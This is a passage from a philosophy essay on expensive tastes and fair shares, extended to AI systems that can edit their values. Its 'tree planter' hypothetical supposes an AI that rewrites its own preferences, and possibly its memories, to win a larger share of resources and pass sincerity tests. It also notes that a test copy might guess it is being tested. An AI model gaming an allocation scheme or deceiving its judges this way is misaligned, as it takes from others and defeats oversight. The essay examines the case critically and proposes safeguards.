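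I don't think the ease of removing a preference can settle the matter. Suppose a £5 pill could remove a person's love of Berg, or her religion. Taking it might mean giving up something she regards as central to her life. *The Taste Approach* discusses ways to deal with people's expensive tastes without first deciding whether to compensate them. One is to make the tastes themselves less expensive, which is attractive when someone is glad to be rid of a taste, but much less so when the taste is a conviction. If an AI system can have convictions of that sort, Cohen's 2004 argument about alienation should apply to them too, even if they are easy to delete.

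Protection for convictions can be exploited, because a system that can edit its tastes might also edit its opinion of them. Shulman and Bostrom think that a digital mind could easily meet a requirement that it endorse its own preferences. The tree planter could give itself a sincere belief that a hillside deserves twice as many trees, and would then hold an expensive judgmental taste. The belief would pass an official's test of sincerity, like the one American employers may apply to religious beliefs.

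Cohen's exception for people who welcome the expense of their taste may apply to this strategist. It wanted to be expensive to satisfy because the expense would bring it a larger share, so it can hardly call the expense bad luck. But after the change its new self may sincerely wish that trees were cheaper, so the exception works only if the judge applies it to the self that made the change.

She could also ask what the original judgment was about. Knight thought it arbitrary to excuse people who acquire a taste because they value its object but not those who acquire it for another reason. The strategist's case gives Cohen a reason to insist on the distinction. Louis took up claret because he thought it was worth loving, and he may have been willing to pay for it himself. The tree planter raised its standards because other people would then have to give it more.

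### What the claimant would otherwise have wanted

If a judge set shares by the preferences each claimant held before the change, the tree planter would get half the resource however it changed its own values. The judge would then have to find out what those earlier preferences were. If she wanted to allow for changes that would have happened anyway, she would also have to know how the claimant would have developed without the prospect of a larger share.

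Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) analysed a closely related problem. In his example, a vegetarian called Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if a friend stops eating meat. Each thinks the arrangement makes the world better. For it to work, each must trust that the other is keeping the bargain, which Ord calls factual trust, and would not have done the same thing without it, which he calls counterfactual trust. Victoria gains nothing by her donations if her friend was about to give up meat anyway.

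People can establish factual trust by showing each other receipts, or by setting aside money that they lose if they cheat. Ord thought that contract law could do little about counterfactual trust. Even the friend may not know whether he would have become a vegetarian next year without the bargain. The problem is smaller when the bargain covers a short period, and when the parties can rely on each other's honest opinion because they are friends or have a known character.

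A claimant who can edit itself undermines the last of these safeguards, because its character before the change may tell us little about its character afterwards. If it also edits its memories, it may honestly report that it always wanted twice as many trees. Ord's advice to keep bargains short would not help much, since a system might revise its values in seconds.

AI systems might also make the problem easier in one respect, because a judge could keep copies of their earlier states. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest preserving the states of early AI systems so that society can compensate them later. A judge with such a copy would not have to rely on anyone's memory of the original preferences. Unlike with Louis, she could also run the copy in similar circumstances, without offering a larger share, and see whether it made the same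 change.

The copy might guess that it was in a test, and if it had interests of its own, it would be wrong to run it merely as evidence and then delete it. Bostrom and Shulman propose a gentler method for other purposes, in which a digital inspector examines a private computer, reports whether anything illegal is happening and then discards its memory of everything else. This would remove much of the intrusion that Cohen had in mind when he joked about the Ministry of Equality. The inspector would still need to know which differences between the old and new values were strategic, and it could not learn this from access alone.

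### When someone else chose the values

The tree planter changed its own values, but in practice a developer would probably choose an AI system's values, at least at first, and the system would have no say in them. By Cohen's original test, such a system is not responsible for being expensive to satisfy, just as a child is not responsible for developing a taste for the eggs her family served.

In the AI case, a developer might profit from giving a system expensive tastes. Suppose a company builds a system that spends whatever it receives on the company's research. The company designs the system to get half as much satisfaction from each unit of the resource as other agents do, so under equal satisfaction the system receives 2/3 of the resource instead of half. The company has carried out the tree planter's strategy, but the judge sees only the system, which is not responsible for its tastes.

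She can separate the claimant's responsibility from the maker's. The system may have a just complaint about its situation, but the company caused that situation, not the system's neighbours. In the case of the baby machine, Shulman and Bostrom mention requiring parents to post a bond that would cover their children's needs, and a similar rule could apply here. The system needs a whole unit to be as satisfied as a neighbour that keeps its half, so the company would have to supply the missing half. The company would then be paying for its research with its own money, and would have no reason to make the system so hard to please.

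The bond fails if the company hides the system or goes bankrupt. Bostrom and Shulman accept that society might sometimes limit the political power of illegally produced copies to remove the incentive to create them, even though the copies have the same moral status as other minds. The same reasoning would allow a judge to refuse extra resources to a system that someone designed to collect them. This may be necessary if the alternative is to let one company multiply such systems without limit, but it penalizes an innocent party for someone else's scheme. We would not refuse a child medical treatment because her parents had deliberately made her ill to get benefits. I would therefore refuse only demands beyond an ordinary share, and would not withhold what a system needs to avoid suffering.

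Makers may be more tempted to build AI systems that want little than ones that want a lot. A company that has to pay its AI workers would like them to want very little, because equality of welfare would then give them very little. Rosa's contentment was suspect because her parents had closed off the life she wanted at twelve. But the original-preferences test cannot help a system built to love its work from its first moment, because it has no earlier ambitions for a judge to restore.

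Shulman and Bostrom point out that programmers must train a system towards one objective or another, so they may have no natural "default" to leave in place. They suggest that it may then be reasonable to choose values with good consequences, and *Propositions* holds that designing an AI's motivations is not generally wrong. But Bostrom and Shulman, who make these claims very tentatively, also deny that a system's consent is enough to protect it if someone engineered that consent. They think we should try not to make minds that will probably lead unhappy lives, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

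A judge deciding a worker's share has a reason not to reduce it because the worker was engineered to be content with little. An equal split would be better because it would leave the worker with resources it could use if its values later changed. It would also give the maker less reason to design workers that accept almost nothing, but only if the worker controlled its share. A system built to hand its wages back to the company would be no better off.

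Bostrom and Shulman also recommend creating minds whose preferences do not conflict strongly with those of existing people and minds, especially if the new minds will be powerful. To follow this advice, a developer must consider what others would have to give up to satisfy a preference before creating a mind that has it. Dworkin wanted people to consider the same thing when forming their ambitions. Many people never have the chance, but a developer who writes down a system's objectives in advance does, and so cannot be excused on that ground.

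### Values that changed for good reasons

If a judge always based an AI system's share of resources on its original values, the system's maker would have a lasting say over what it was owed. The judge would also treat a system that changed its values because it had learned something like one that changed them to receive more. For example, a system built to manage a wildlife reserve might study the animals, conclude that its cheapest way of controlling their numbers causes them great pain, and switch to a method that costs twice as much. It would then get half as much of what it values from each unit of resources.

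Formally, this is the same change that the tree planter made. Under equal satisfaction, with one other agent, the manager's share would also rise from 1/2 to 2/3. Measuring the manager's satisfaction by its original values would prevent this, but only by counting the painful method as a success, just as measuring Hanna's satisfaction by her old preferences would mean counting cheap meat as a benefit to her.

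The judge can accept the manager's new view of what counts as running the reserve well and still announce beforehand that no system's share will rise because it has revised its values. A system with good reasons to change would still have those reasons, but the tree planter would have nothing to gain from changing. This rule is simpler than trying to discover each system's motives, and it protects the neighbours from both kinds of system.

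The rule is hard on the manager, who can now look after only half as much of the reserve. The judge might soften it by reviewing the share after several years, on the ground that a value that has disadvantaged its holder for that long is probably sincere. But a patient person could fake the value until the review, and a few years of disadvantage might matter little to a system that does not age.

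A better remedy is available when other people can assess the reasons. If the cheap method causes great pain, the animals' suffering may justify more money for the reserve, and the manager can argue for the money without mentioning its own satisfaction. Its neighbours could accept the argument even if they thought the manager had no feelings. The tree planter has no comparable argument for the second tree, unless the hillside needs it.
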